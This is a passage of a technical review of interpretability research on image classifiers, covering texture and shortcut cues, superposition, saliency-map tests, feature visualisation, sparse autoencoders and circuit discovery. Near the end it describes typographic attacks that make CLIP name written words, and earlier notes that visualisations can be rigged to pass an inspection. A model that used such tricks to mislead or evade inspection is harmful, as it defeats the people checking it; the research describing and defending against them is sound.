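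Traditional computer vision tried a similar approach, using approximations and a lot of engineering, and convolutional networks performed far better. The commenter thinks the networks won by learning heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work), such as spotting a distinctive texture. Any system that performs as well may have to be a huge collection of such rules. Human vision may also rely on them, since people see faces on Mars and religious figures in toast.

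The sharp fall in ImageNet error with deep networks supports part of this argument. It shows that learned features beat hand-designed ones, but not what the winning networks learned or that no readable classifier could have matched them.

Khurshudov's post contains the best-known example of such a heuristic. He suspected that networks told the big cats apart by their coats and not by anatomy such as jaws or paws. To test this, he gave a photograph of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet. The network classified it as a jaguar (ImageNet class 290). He also tried recognition services from Clarifai, Wolfram, Microsoft and Google, and reported that none of them could recognize the sofa once he turned it on its side.

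His explanation was that spots are a very efficient cue. A leopard's outline changes greatly with its pose, but almost any photograph of one shows spots, and convolutional filters can detect them anywhere in the image. Leopard-print sofas are also rare. In a training set with 99 leopards and one such sofa, a rule that labels everything a leopard is wrong only 1 percent of the time.

A single photograph can show that spots are sometimes enough to produce the label, but measuring how much networks depend on texture in general requires a larger experiment.

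### Texture or shape?

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and networks on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. For an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a score of 64 percent. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96 percent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22 percent of the time.

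Some networks classify an image only by adding up evidence from small patches, each processed separately. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show a whole animal, the correct label was still among the network's top five guesses for 70 percent of ImageNet images, compared with 93 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without relating distant parts of an object to each other.

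ResNet-50 can classify images by shape, but the ordinary training images did not require it to. Geirhos and colleagues repainted those images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape rather than texture 81 percent of the time.

Recent work has considerably weakened the claim that networks recognise objects by texture and people by shape, which many researchers treated as established for several years. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the style transfer used in the original study spread texture over the background as well as the object, which gave texture an unfair advantage. Participants in that study also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

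Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time, instead of using conflicting cues, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They removed texture by smoothing the image while keeping its edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A coarse grid breaks up the overall outline, and a finer one also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels.

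| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP vision transformer, trained on images with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% |

On these figures, the basic ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape and much less on texture, and the CLIP model's results are very close to people's. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind, and that shuffling creates artificial edges, which may cause a network to misclassify images for reasons unrelated to shape.

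Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often can't tell what the original images show, a further problem that Geirhos and colleagues had also noticed. When 88 people were asked to identify the textures, their agreement was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.80 with a new set of images, each showing a clear texture or a clear shape. A basic ResNet-50 has a texture share of 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, which means it favors neither texture nor shape on the new test.

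*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) raises a similar doubt. It found that erasing the background texture from the test images raised a network's shape score on the old test about as much as training on repainted images did, even though the network itself was unchanged. The score therefore depends partly on how researchers make the test images.

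The dispute continues. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still rely more on texture than shape, but that guiding their training with language shifts them towards shape. Its test also pits the shape of one category against the texture of another, so the same doubts may apply. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models, which learn what images look like as well as how to label them, rely on shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do. These generative models partly resemble the commenter's readable model, but their weights are no easier to read.

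Standard networks can classify many images correctly using small local cues, such as textures or fragments of shape, and the cues they use depend on the training data. Burgert and colleagues found that the same ResNet-50 design depended more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. Someone who understood how one of these networks worked could not assume that another worked the same way.

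Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training and found that the more accurate ones made more use of both shape and texture. This fits the commenter's argument fairly well. If the pattern holds generally, more accurate networks have more cues for a reader to untangle. But the result is only a correlation, and it covers two broad types of cue, not a huge collection of heuristics.

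### Shortcuts that people cannot see

Networks also learn shortcuts, such as the snow behind the bears. Unlike a leopard's spots, these cues have little to do with the intended task, but they predict the label in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem, and that animals and people may learn shortcuts too. Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from the people watching him (*GridVQA-X*, 2026).

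Some cues, unlike snow, are practically invisible even to people looking for them. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) studies such cues, including the traces that a camera or JPEG compression leaves in the pixels. These traces can predict what is in a picture because people photograph different things in different ways. In a large set of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds differ from pictures of kitchens in exposure time.

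To show that such correlations cause the problem, the team created artificial ones. They assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 compression settings and trained several networks, varying how often images had their category's setting. The stronger the correlation, the better a network did on test images with the same pattern of compression. Networks trained with strong correlations did worse on the original test images because they had partly learned to recognise compression instead of objects.

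The natural correlation in ImageNet is 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, far weaker than most of those the team created. But a network trained on the ordinary images still encoded more about compression than one trained on images with no correlation. Blurring images, altering their colours and turning some grey during training greatly reduced this effect.

Shortcuts of this kind make a network especially hard to read. A saliency map might highlight the football pitch, and the viewer would conclude that the network had recognised grass and white lines. The map would not show that the network was responding to compression noise in the same area, so the viewer would have to think of that cue before they could look for it.

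Models that combine vision with language can answer from general knowledge instead of from the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests whether a model counts an animal's legs or recalls the usual number, using pictures of 91 animals with one extra leg each, such as a five-legged dog. *CounterCount* (2026), which tests counting in a similar way, reports that a series of studies have found models giving the usual answer when the picture shows something else.

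These experiments measure behaviour, and together they are strong evidence that networks use shortcuts when shortcuts work on the training data. They are weaker evidence that accurate vision requires a vast number of heuristics, because the cues networks use change readily with the data and the training method. Having many heuristics also wouldn't be enough to make a network unreadable. A patient team could work through ten thousand of them if each had its own place in the network, but heuristics usually aren't separated that way.

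### Features spread over many units

An image classifier would be much easier to read if each unit stood for one feature, meaning one property of the input that the network represents internally. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal ImageNet classifier in which one unit responds only to the colour red, another to left-facing curves and another to dog snouts. Some real units come close to this, such as those in the image classifier InceptionV1 that clearly detect curves.

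Many other units are polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. If a unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, a high activation does not show which of them is in the image. The weights leading out of the unit are also hard to interpret, because the same weights apply whether a cat or a car activated it.

Sometimes a layer is hard to read only because its features don't line up with its individual units. For example, a layer might have two units and two features, where one feature produces activations of (0.71, 0.71) and the other (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so a reader could separate them by rotating the axes. Elhage and colleagues explain that functions like the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero, make features more likely to line up with single units but do not guarantee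 it.

Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, is harder to undo. For example, a layer with two units has superposition if it stores three features.

### Three features in two dimensions

To fit three features into two units as evenly as possible, place their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the layer stores the sum of their directions. The network reads a feature back by multiplying the stored numbers by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adding the results, and applying a ReLU to the total. Before the ReLU, each feature present contributes 1 to its own total and −0.5 to each of the other two, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

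| Features present, each with strength 1 | Stored activations | Readout for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the interference is entirely negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is perfect. When two are present, each is read out at half its true strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and the layer's activations are zero, just as they would be with no features present.

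How well this scheme works depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is present in 10 percent of images, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 2.8 percent of images, so the network can represent a third feature with little interference. If each is present in half of all images, two or more coincide half the time and the scheme is nearly useless. Most visual features are rare. For example, most parts of most images contain no dog's head.

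Elhage and colleagues showed that training can discover such arrangements without any instruction to do so. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, and *b* is a bias. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Some of these small networks also arranged features in triangles.

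When feature directions form a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature produces a false reading of about +0.31 for each neighbour. A ReLU alone does not remove these readings because they are positive. Adding a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU removes them, but it also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

Large layers have vastly more room. A layer with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. If the cosine between any two directions may be as large as ε, a standard argument about random directions guarantees at least

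e^(ε²n/4)

of them. For ε = 0.2, which allows angles from about 78 to 102 degrees, this is about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and 485 million in 2,000. A network can't use them all freely, because interference adds up. If 25 other features are active and each adds or subtracts 0.2 at random, the typical error is √25 × 0.2 = 1, which is as large as the signal.

Researchers have shown conclusively that superposition occurs in small networks, because there they know every feature in advance and can see where each one ends up. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition would produce the polysemantic neurons found in real classifiers, but so would badly chosen axes. Researchers try to separate the overlapping features with sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from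 a large dictionary.

It is also unclear what such a dictionary should contain, because "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, which is too broad, or as a property that people understand, which excludes anything a network learns before people understand it. They settled on a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

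### Is every feature a direction?

In the superposition hypothesis, each feature is still a single direction, and more activation along it means more of the feature. If that is true, reading a network means finding the right directions. Several results suggest that it isn't always true, although the most detailed ones come from language models.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that some language models store the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, which takes two dimensions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to work out which day comes a given number of days after another. The paper also concluded that the circle represents time continuously, so a point between Monday and Tuesday would represent a time between the two.

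Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that last claim in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found evidence against it. They moved a model's activations around the circle in equal steps and measured how the later layers responded. The response barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. Activations from ordinary web text also clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty.

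The circular arrangement is real, but the model seems to treat it as seven separate states. Seven spokes in a plane resemble seven overlapping directions, so the simple picture partly holds. This case also shows how easily a neat shape can mislead a reader about what a network represents.

The most relevant evidence on vision comes from *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of DINO, a vision network that learns from images without labels. Using a dictionary of 32,000 features, the study found that classification relied partly on "Elsewhere" detectors, which few people would think to look for because they respond everywhere in an image except on the object.

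The same study suggests that DINO's concepts may be regions of activation space instead of directions. On this view, each activation is a blend of a few typical examples, and pushing it further along a line eventually moves it out of the concept's region instead of strengthening the concept. The evidence for this is preliminary. If this view is right, more than one set of concepts could explain the same activations, and a reader would have to look beyond a single layer to choose between them.

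## What can current tools reveal inside a vision model?

Researchers have built several tools to find out what a vision network responds to. Heat maps show which parts of an image affected a label. Synthetic images show what most strongly activates a single unit. Sparse autoencoders split a layer's activations into features, though researchers have not settled what a feature is. Circuit methods trace the connections behind a particular label. Any of these tools can produce a convincing but wrong explanation, so researchers also try to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes.

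### Heat maps

To make a heat map (also called a saliency or attribution map), an engineer supplies a trained network, one image and one label. Software then calculates a number for each pixel or patch and displays the numbers as colours over the image. Methods differ in how they calculate these numbers.

The oldest method uses the gradient. If *F* is the network's score for the label and *x* is the image, the map is

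M(x) = |∂F/∂x|

A pixel gets a high value if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. This can miss evidence that the image contains in abundance. Suppose the score for "zebra" rises with the amount of striped texture until it reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that F = min(1, x). At x = 3 the gradient is zero, and the stripes get no credit even though the score would vanish without them. A method called integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a blank image *x′* to the real one:

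M(x) = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ F′(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the zebra example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The stripes get 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the whole score.

Grad-CAM, probably the most familiar method, works on a late layer instead of the pixels. Each filter in that layer produces a grid of activations. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the label's score over each grid, multiplies the grid by that average, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero. Other methods cover parts of the image and record how far the score drops. For transformers, attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the output. Its map does not depend on the label, so a photograph of a cat and a dog produces the same map for either label.

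An engineer can tell from a faithful map that the highlighted areas strongly affected the label for that image, but not which property of those areas mattered. It is hard to know whether a map is faithful, and for several years researchers judged this largely by whether the map looked right.

### Maps of a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a saliency map can look right without explaining the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has learned nothing about the real link between images and labels,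 so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed. Its maps of a bird hardly changed as the network's weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps strikingly resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network at all. An edge detector can therefore produce much the same neat outline of a bird that people had taken as evidence that the network recognised birds.

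The integrated gradients maps still showed the bird after several layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. The formula multiplies the gradient by the image itself, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

These tests became standard for new methods, but their results depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built tasks in which each image held two objects and only one determined the label. For example, one network learned to name a digit and another to name a shape in the same pictures. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. The paper concluded that the sanity checks give no reason to prefer plain gradients over guided backpropagation. It also noted that nobody knows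 what the "correct" map is, which is the basic difficulty with all such tests.

### Measuring faithfulness by removing patches

Most recent studies measure an importance map's faithfulness by experiment. A deletion test removes patches from the image in the map's order of importance, highest first, and records the network's confidence in the label after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence drops early and the area under the confidence curve is small. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so a faithful map gives a large area.

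*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) combines two deletion tests in a single score:

faithfulness = area (least important first) − area (most important first)

The test sets the 196 patches of an image to zero one at a time. On ImageNet, the paper's own method, BiCAM, scores 0.55 − 0.17 = 0.38, and attention rollout scores 0.47 − 0.21 ≈ 0.27 (the inputs are rounded). A random ranking would average about zero, because its two curves would differ only by chance.

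Such scores depend on how a patch is "removed". If it is replaced with a black square, the network may react to the square itself, since its training images may not have included one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how the removal method affects the scores, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Three of the four methods tested replaced the patch with a fixed brightness, and the fourth, attention masking, excluded it from the network's calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

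| How patches were removed | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The best maps barely beat a random order with black patches, but beat it easily with attention masking. The maps and the network are the same in every row, so a researcher who tried only black patches could wrongly conclude that no method worked. The two best methods also switch order, though the change is within the statistical uncertainty.

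Most of the methods that produce a separate map for each label highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their deletion scores differed considerably. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout scored about the same but drew noticeably different maps of healthy scans. A radiologist therefore can't pick the faithful map by eye. The classifier was right on only 57 percent of its 116 test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues do not know whether the methods would rank the same way on a stronger classifier.

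Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 heat-map methods on eight networks, from a convolutional network to several kinds of transformer. The methods' rankings on the convolutional network did not reliably carry over to the transformers. This matters because most of the evidence for the popular methods comes from convolutional networks. Grad-CAM and its relatives did best on a common test of whether a map falls inside a box drawn around the object, but a stricter pixel-level test showed that the box test had mostly been too easy.

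Tests of that kind also measure whether a map highlights the object, which is different from whether it faithfully shows what the classifier used. A faithful map of the classifier that recognised bears by the snow behind them would highlight the snow, so it would score poorly on a test that rewards maps for highlighting the animal.

### Images that maximise a unit's activation

Feature visualisation explains a part of the network instead of a decision. An engineer picks a unit, and the software searches for an image that activates it as strongly as possible. The procedure resembles training with the roles reversed, because the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Starting from noise, the software repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that increases

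s(x) − λR(x)

where *s* is the unit's activation and *R* is a penalty for unnatural images, such as those with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. Without the penalty, the search tends to end in high-frequency noise that excites the unit and means nothing to a person.

The resulting picture shows one input that drives the unit very hard. It is useful for guessing what the unit detects, but it is weak evidence of how the unit responds to photographs. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the most extreme input can be quite unlike typical ones, and the picture depends on the designer's choice of penalty as well as on the unit.

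In 2023 Robert Geirhos, Roland Zimmermann and others showed that these pictures can be misleading. They modified networks so that a unit's visualisation displayed a pattern they had chosen, while its response to natural images stayed almost the same. This works because a network can distinguish synthetic images from photographs and process them along different routes. The team also found signs of separate routes in an unmodified network. A dishonest developer could use the manipulation to pass an inspection, but the evidence from the unmodified network matters more for everyday use because it means that a visualisation may activate parts of a network that photographs hardly activate.

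An alternative to generating synthetic images is to search a large collection for the photographs that activate the unit most. Judy Borowski and colleagues reported in 2021 that such photographs helped people understand units better than synthetic images did. But a collection contains only what someone photographed, and the top few images may show only a narrow part of what the unit responds to.

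Zhou and colleagues try to get the benefits of both. They use a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images, and steer it towards images that activate a feature. Ideally the generated images follow the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β · s(x))

where *p(x)* is the probability of a natural image and *β* sets the strength of the steering. With β = 1, an image that activates the feature by 2 more than another becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to it. No image is excluded outright, and unnatural images stay rare because *p* is tiny for them.

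They compared this method with two earlier ones on 100 features of the vision network DINOv3. Four people and two AI models saw sets of four generated images and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set shared a meaning. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for an advanced form of feature visualisation and 1.95 for a method that steers the image generator with text prompts. The panel was small, and a clear common theme doesn't prove that the feature detects that theme. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that favouring natural images can hide unnatural-looking evidence that the network uses, which would include traces of image compression and similar shortcuts.

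### Reading the weights of InceptionV1

*Thread: Circuits* (2020), a series of articles by Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to go from pictures of units to a mechanism. They studied InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier from 2014, and began with units that seemed to detect curves.

Besides visualising the units, researchers studying curve detectors in a vision model checked that photographs and simple drawings of curves activated the same ones. As they rotated a curve, one unit's response faded while that of the unit tuned to the next angle grew. They then read the weights and found that each curve detector adds evidence from short line detectors arranged along the curve and subtracts evidence from lines running the wrong way. Finally, they wrote weights by hand following this recipe and got artificial curve detectors that behaved much like the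 learned ones, so their description of how the detectors work is probably mostly correct.

A car detector later in the network takes input from units for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights are positive for windows at the top of its field of view and negative for windows at the bottom, and the other way round for wheels. A person can read this as the rule that a car has windows above and wheels below.

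But in the next layer, the network spread its car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. This is called superposition, and it limits the method, because reading weights unit by unit works where each unit has one meaning. Even there, skilled people took a long time to describe a small part of one network.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the most popular remedy for superposition. An engineer runs a large set of images through the vision network, collects the activations of one layer, and trains a second, much simpler network to compress and rebuild them. If *x* is the list of activations for one image patch, a common version works as follows:

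- encoder: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b
- loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The list *z* is several times longer than *x* and has one entry for each feature. TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of *W_dec* is the direction of one feature, so the decoder rebuilds the activations as a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its entry in *z*. An older version uses a ReLU instead of TopK and adds a penalty, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), to the loss to push most of the entries to zero.

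Sparse dictionary learning produces a set of features, each a direction in a layer's activation space, and a short list of the features active in each image patch. The loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features. People interpret the features afterwards, usually by looking at the images that activate each one most. A low loss is evidence that the layer's activations are approximately sums of a few directions, but it doesn't show that the network uses those directions or that a name such as "wheel" is right.

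The rebuilding is also imperfect. In the earlier example of three features in two units, an encoder with the three directions as its weights would read features A and B at half strength when both were present. The decoder would then return (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87). Training can find a better compromise, but no encoder of this simple form is exact for every combination of the three features.

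### Can people understand the features?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) compared six vision transformers by testing their sparse-autoencoder features on people. Two of the models are supervised. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, which developers train on very large image collections for reuse in many tasks.

In earlier studies, participants saw some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this design by replacing the strongly activating images with nearly uninformative ones. Participants should then have been guessing, but they still chose correctly 60 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 54 percent for a transformer. They could work out what the unit did not detect and pick the other image. Correcting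 for this effect reversed an earlier ranking of the two networks.

The new study removed the choice. For each model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer, with 38 active features per patch out of 7,680 (3,840 for the smallest model). They took 559 ImageNet images from different categories and selected the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction for each image. Participants saw a synthetic image of the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where it was active. In one experiment, they then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in words.

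The click score accounts for features that cover much of an image. A click on a spot of average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. If the average lies at the 60th percentile of an image's heat map and someone clicks at the 90th, the score is 50 + 50 × (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 87.5. One measure for descriptions is how well the words match the feature's images according to CLIP, where chance is 0.19. Another is how closely independent descriptions agree. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed the attention checks and met the other quality rules.

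| Model | Click score | Match of words to images | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base size | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than the supervised model of the same size, with click scores 6 to 15 points lower. On word matching, measured from chance, CLIP scores 8 percent lower than the base-size supervised model and SigLIP 24 percent lower, though the raw differences are small. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicks and on agreement, so confidence is a poor guide to understanding here too.

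Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance on image classification, on outlining objects or on grouping the parts of an object. They conclude that interpretability is independent of capability, but the data support only a weaker claim. With six models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. All six correlations with classification and outlining were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, and a real trade-off might produce such values in a sample this small. The study shows that models don't automatically become easier to interpret as they become more capable, but it doesn't rule out that they tend to become harder to interpret.

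Locality, the degree to which a feature is active in one confined area, did correlate with click scores (0.91) and word matching (0.99). DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, did much better on clicks than DINOv2. This suggests developers could train for readability, but nobody has yet changed locality alone and measured the effect.

The click scores also share a weakness of heat maps, because a heat map determines the "right" place to click. Rescoring the same clicks with a second heat-map method left the base-size supervised model on top but cut its lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4. The small supervised model fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP, while DINOv2 and SigLIP remained clearly behind. The finding is therefore solid for DINOv2 and SigLIP but less certain for the other models.

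The dictionaries also vary between training runs. When the team trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random start, between 50 percent (CLIP) and 84 percent (DINOv2) of the original features had a counterpart within 60 degrees in the new dictionary. Both supervised models stayed ahead of all four foundation models when the comparison was restricted to these stable features. Still, a feature that appears in one run but not the next is hard to cite in a safety case.

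### Circuits in vision transformers

A dictionary lists what a layer represents but doesn't show how the network computes it. Circuit methods look for the subset of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. The InceptionV1 researchers found circuits by reading the network's weights. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for circuits in vision transformers with a method called Vi-CD.

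The components in the analysis are attention heads, which mix information between patches, and blocks that process each patch separately. Each component adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. Each route from an earlier component to a later one is a connection, or edge. Earlier work on vision mostly selected whole units or channels. Selecting edges is more precise, because a component that takes part in several computations can keep its connection for one and lose it for another.

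To find the circuit for "zebra", the method needs 128 zebra photographs that the network classifies correctly, each with a copy in which software has erased the zebra and filled the gap with plausible background. It then tests the edges one by one. For each edge, it replaces the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the copy. If the score for "zebra" hardly drops, the edge leaves the circuit for good. The input to a component *v* is therefore

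input to v = Σ [ iₑ · r(original) + (1 − iₑ) · r(copy) ]

where the sum runs over the edges into *v*, *r* is the signal on an edge, and *iₑ* is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not.

Faithfulness here has an exact definition. If *M* is a measure of performance, a circuit is faithful when

M(whole network) − M(circuit alone) ≤ ε

for some small *ε*. The team used accuracy on the target class for *M*. On a standard supervised transformer, circuits with fewer than 10 percent of the edges kept nearly perfect accuracy. The best competing method, adapted from work on language models, needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. Circuits for similar classes also overlapped. The circuit for one breed of corgi shared far more edges with that of the other breed than with the circuit for a revolver.

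Every test image for the zebra circuit contains a zebra, so a circuit that always answered "zebra" would score perfectly on this measure. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes and checking that the merged circuit can tell the classes apart. The background also remains in the copies, so an edge that carries only background carries the same signal in both versions and drops out. This intentionally focuses the circuit on the object, but the method would therefore miss a classifier's reliance on snow to recognise bears.

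The search found different circuits for the same class when it used different sets of photographs. These circuits had a Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.6 to 0.8, and about a third of edges appeared in at least 90 percent of runs. The team suggests that the network has several overlapping ways to recognise the same thing, so the search yields a range of plausible circuits rather than a single true one. Using more photographs made the results more consistent.

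### Changing behaviour through a circuit

If a circuit carries out a computation, then interfering with it should change the network's behaviour predictably. Żukowska and colleagues tested this on typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word on an image and the network names the word instead of the object. CLIP is prone to these attacks because it learned from images with captions.

The team compared images with and without the added text, found the circuit that carries the effect, and calculated the average direction *v* in which the text shifts the activations at each point of the circuit. When the network runs, they subtract that direction from the activations *h*:

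h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · v, with c = (h · v)/‖v‖²

With α = 1, this removes the whole component of *h* along *v*. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The table shows averages for words that work well as attacks, before and after steering.

| Text on the image | Attack succeeds | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
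| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The team reports results at the steering strength that cuts successful attacks by 90 percent, so the size of that drop is not a finding. The useful result is the loss of accuracy on clean images, which is just over 1 point for the first two kinds of text and about 7 points for the third. Steering the same number of edges from outside the circuit did not reduce attacks until it had seriously damaged the network's accuracy. This comparison is better evidence than the faithfulness score that the circuit is involved in reading text.

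A second experiment gives a less clear-cut result. CLIP had to match images to captions, some of which had words for weapons and other dangers inserted. The unmodified network wrongly retrieved these altered captions for 11.7 percent of harmless images. Steering with circuits for three types of gun lowered this to between 4.9 and 5.7 percent, while steering random edges lowered it to about 9 percent. Roughly two fifths of the improvement therefore came from disturbing the network at all, and the rest from choosing the right edges.

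The experiments cover two medium-sized models. The paper describes circuits for every ImageNet class, although its appendix lists settings for only 20. The search takes a lot of computation because it has to test each edge at least once, and Żukowska and colleagues leave the largest transformers to future work.

### The part nobody has explained

The autoencoders of Colin and colleagues account for 71 to 90 percent of the variation in the activations they reconstruct. Nobody knows what the remaining 10 to 29 percent does. It may be noise, but a small variation in activations can determine a label, so these percentages don't measure how much of the network's behaviour the autoencoders explain. The study covers only the last layer of each network, so it describes the result of the computation but not the steps that led to it.

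A circuit identifies the steps in a network's computation but not what each step represents. It may show that an attention head in layer 3 must pass its output to a block in layer 7 for the network to recognise a zebra, but not whether that output carries information about stripes, legs or something that people have no word for. Żukowska and colleagues propose combining the edges between components with an analysis of the units inside those components. Even then, a collection of class circuits would describe only how the network succeeds, because the search uses only photographs that the network classifies correctly. An engineer investigating a pedestrian detector most wants to understand the photographs it gets wrong.

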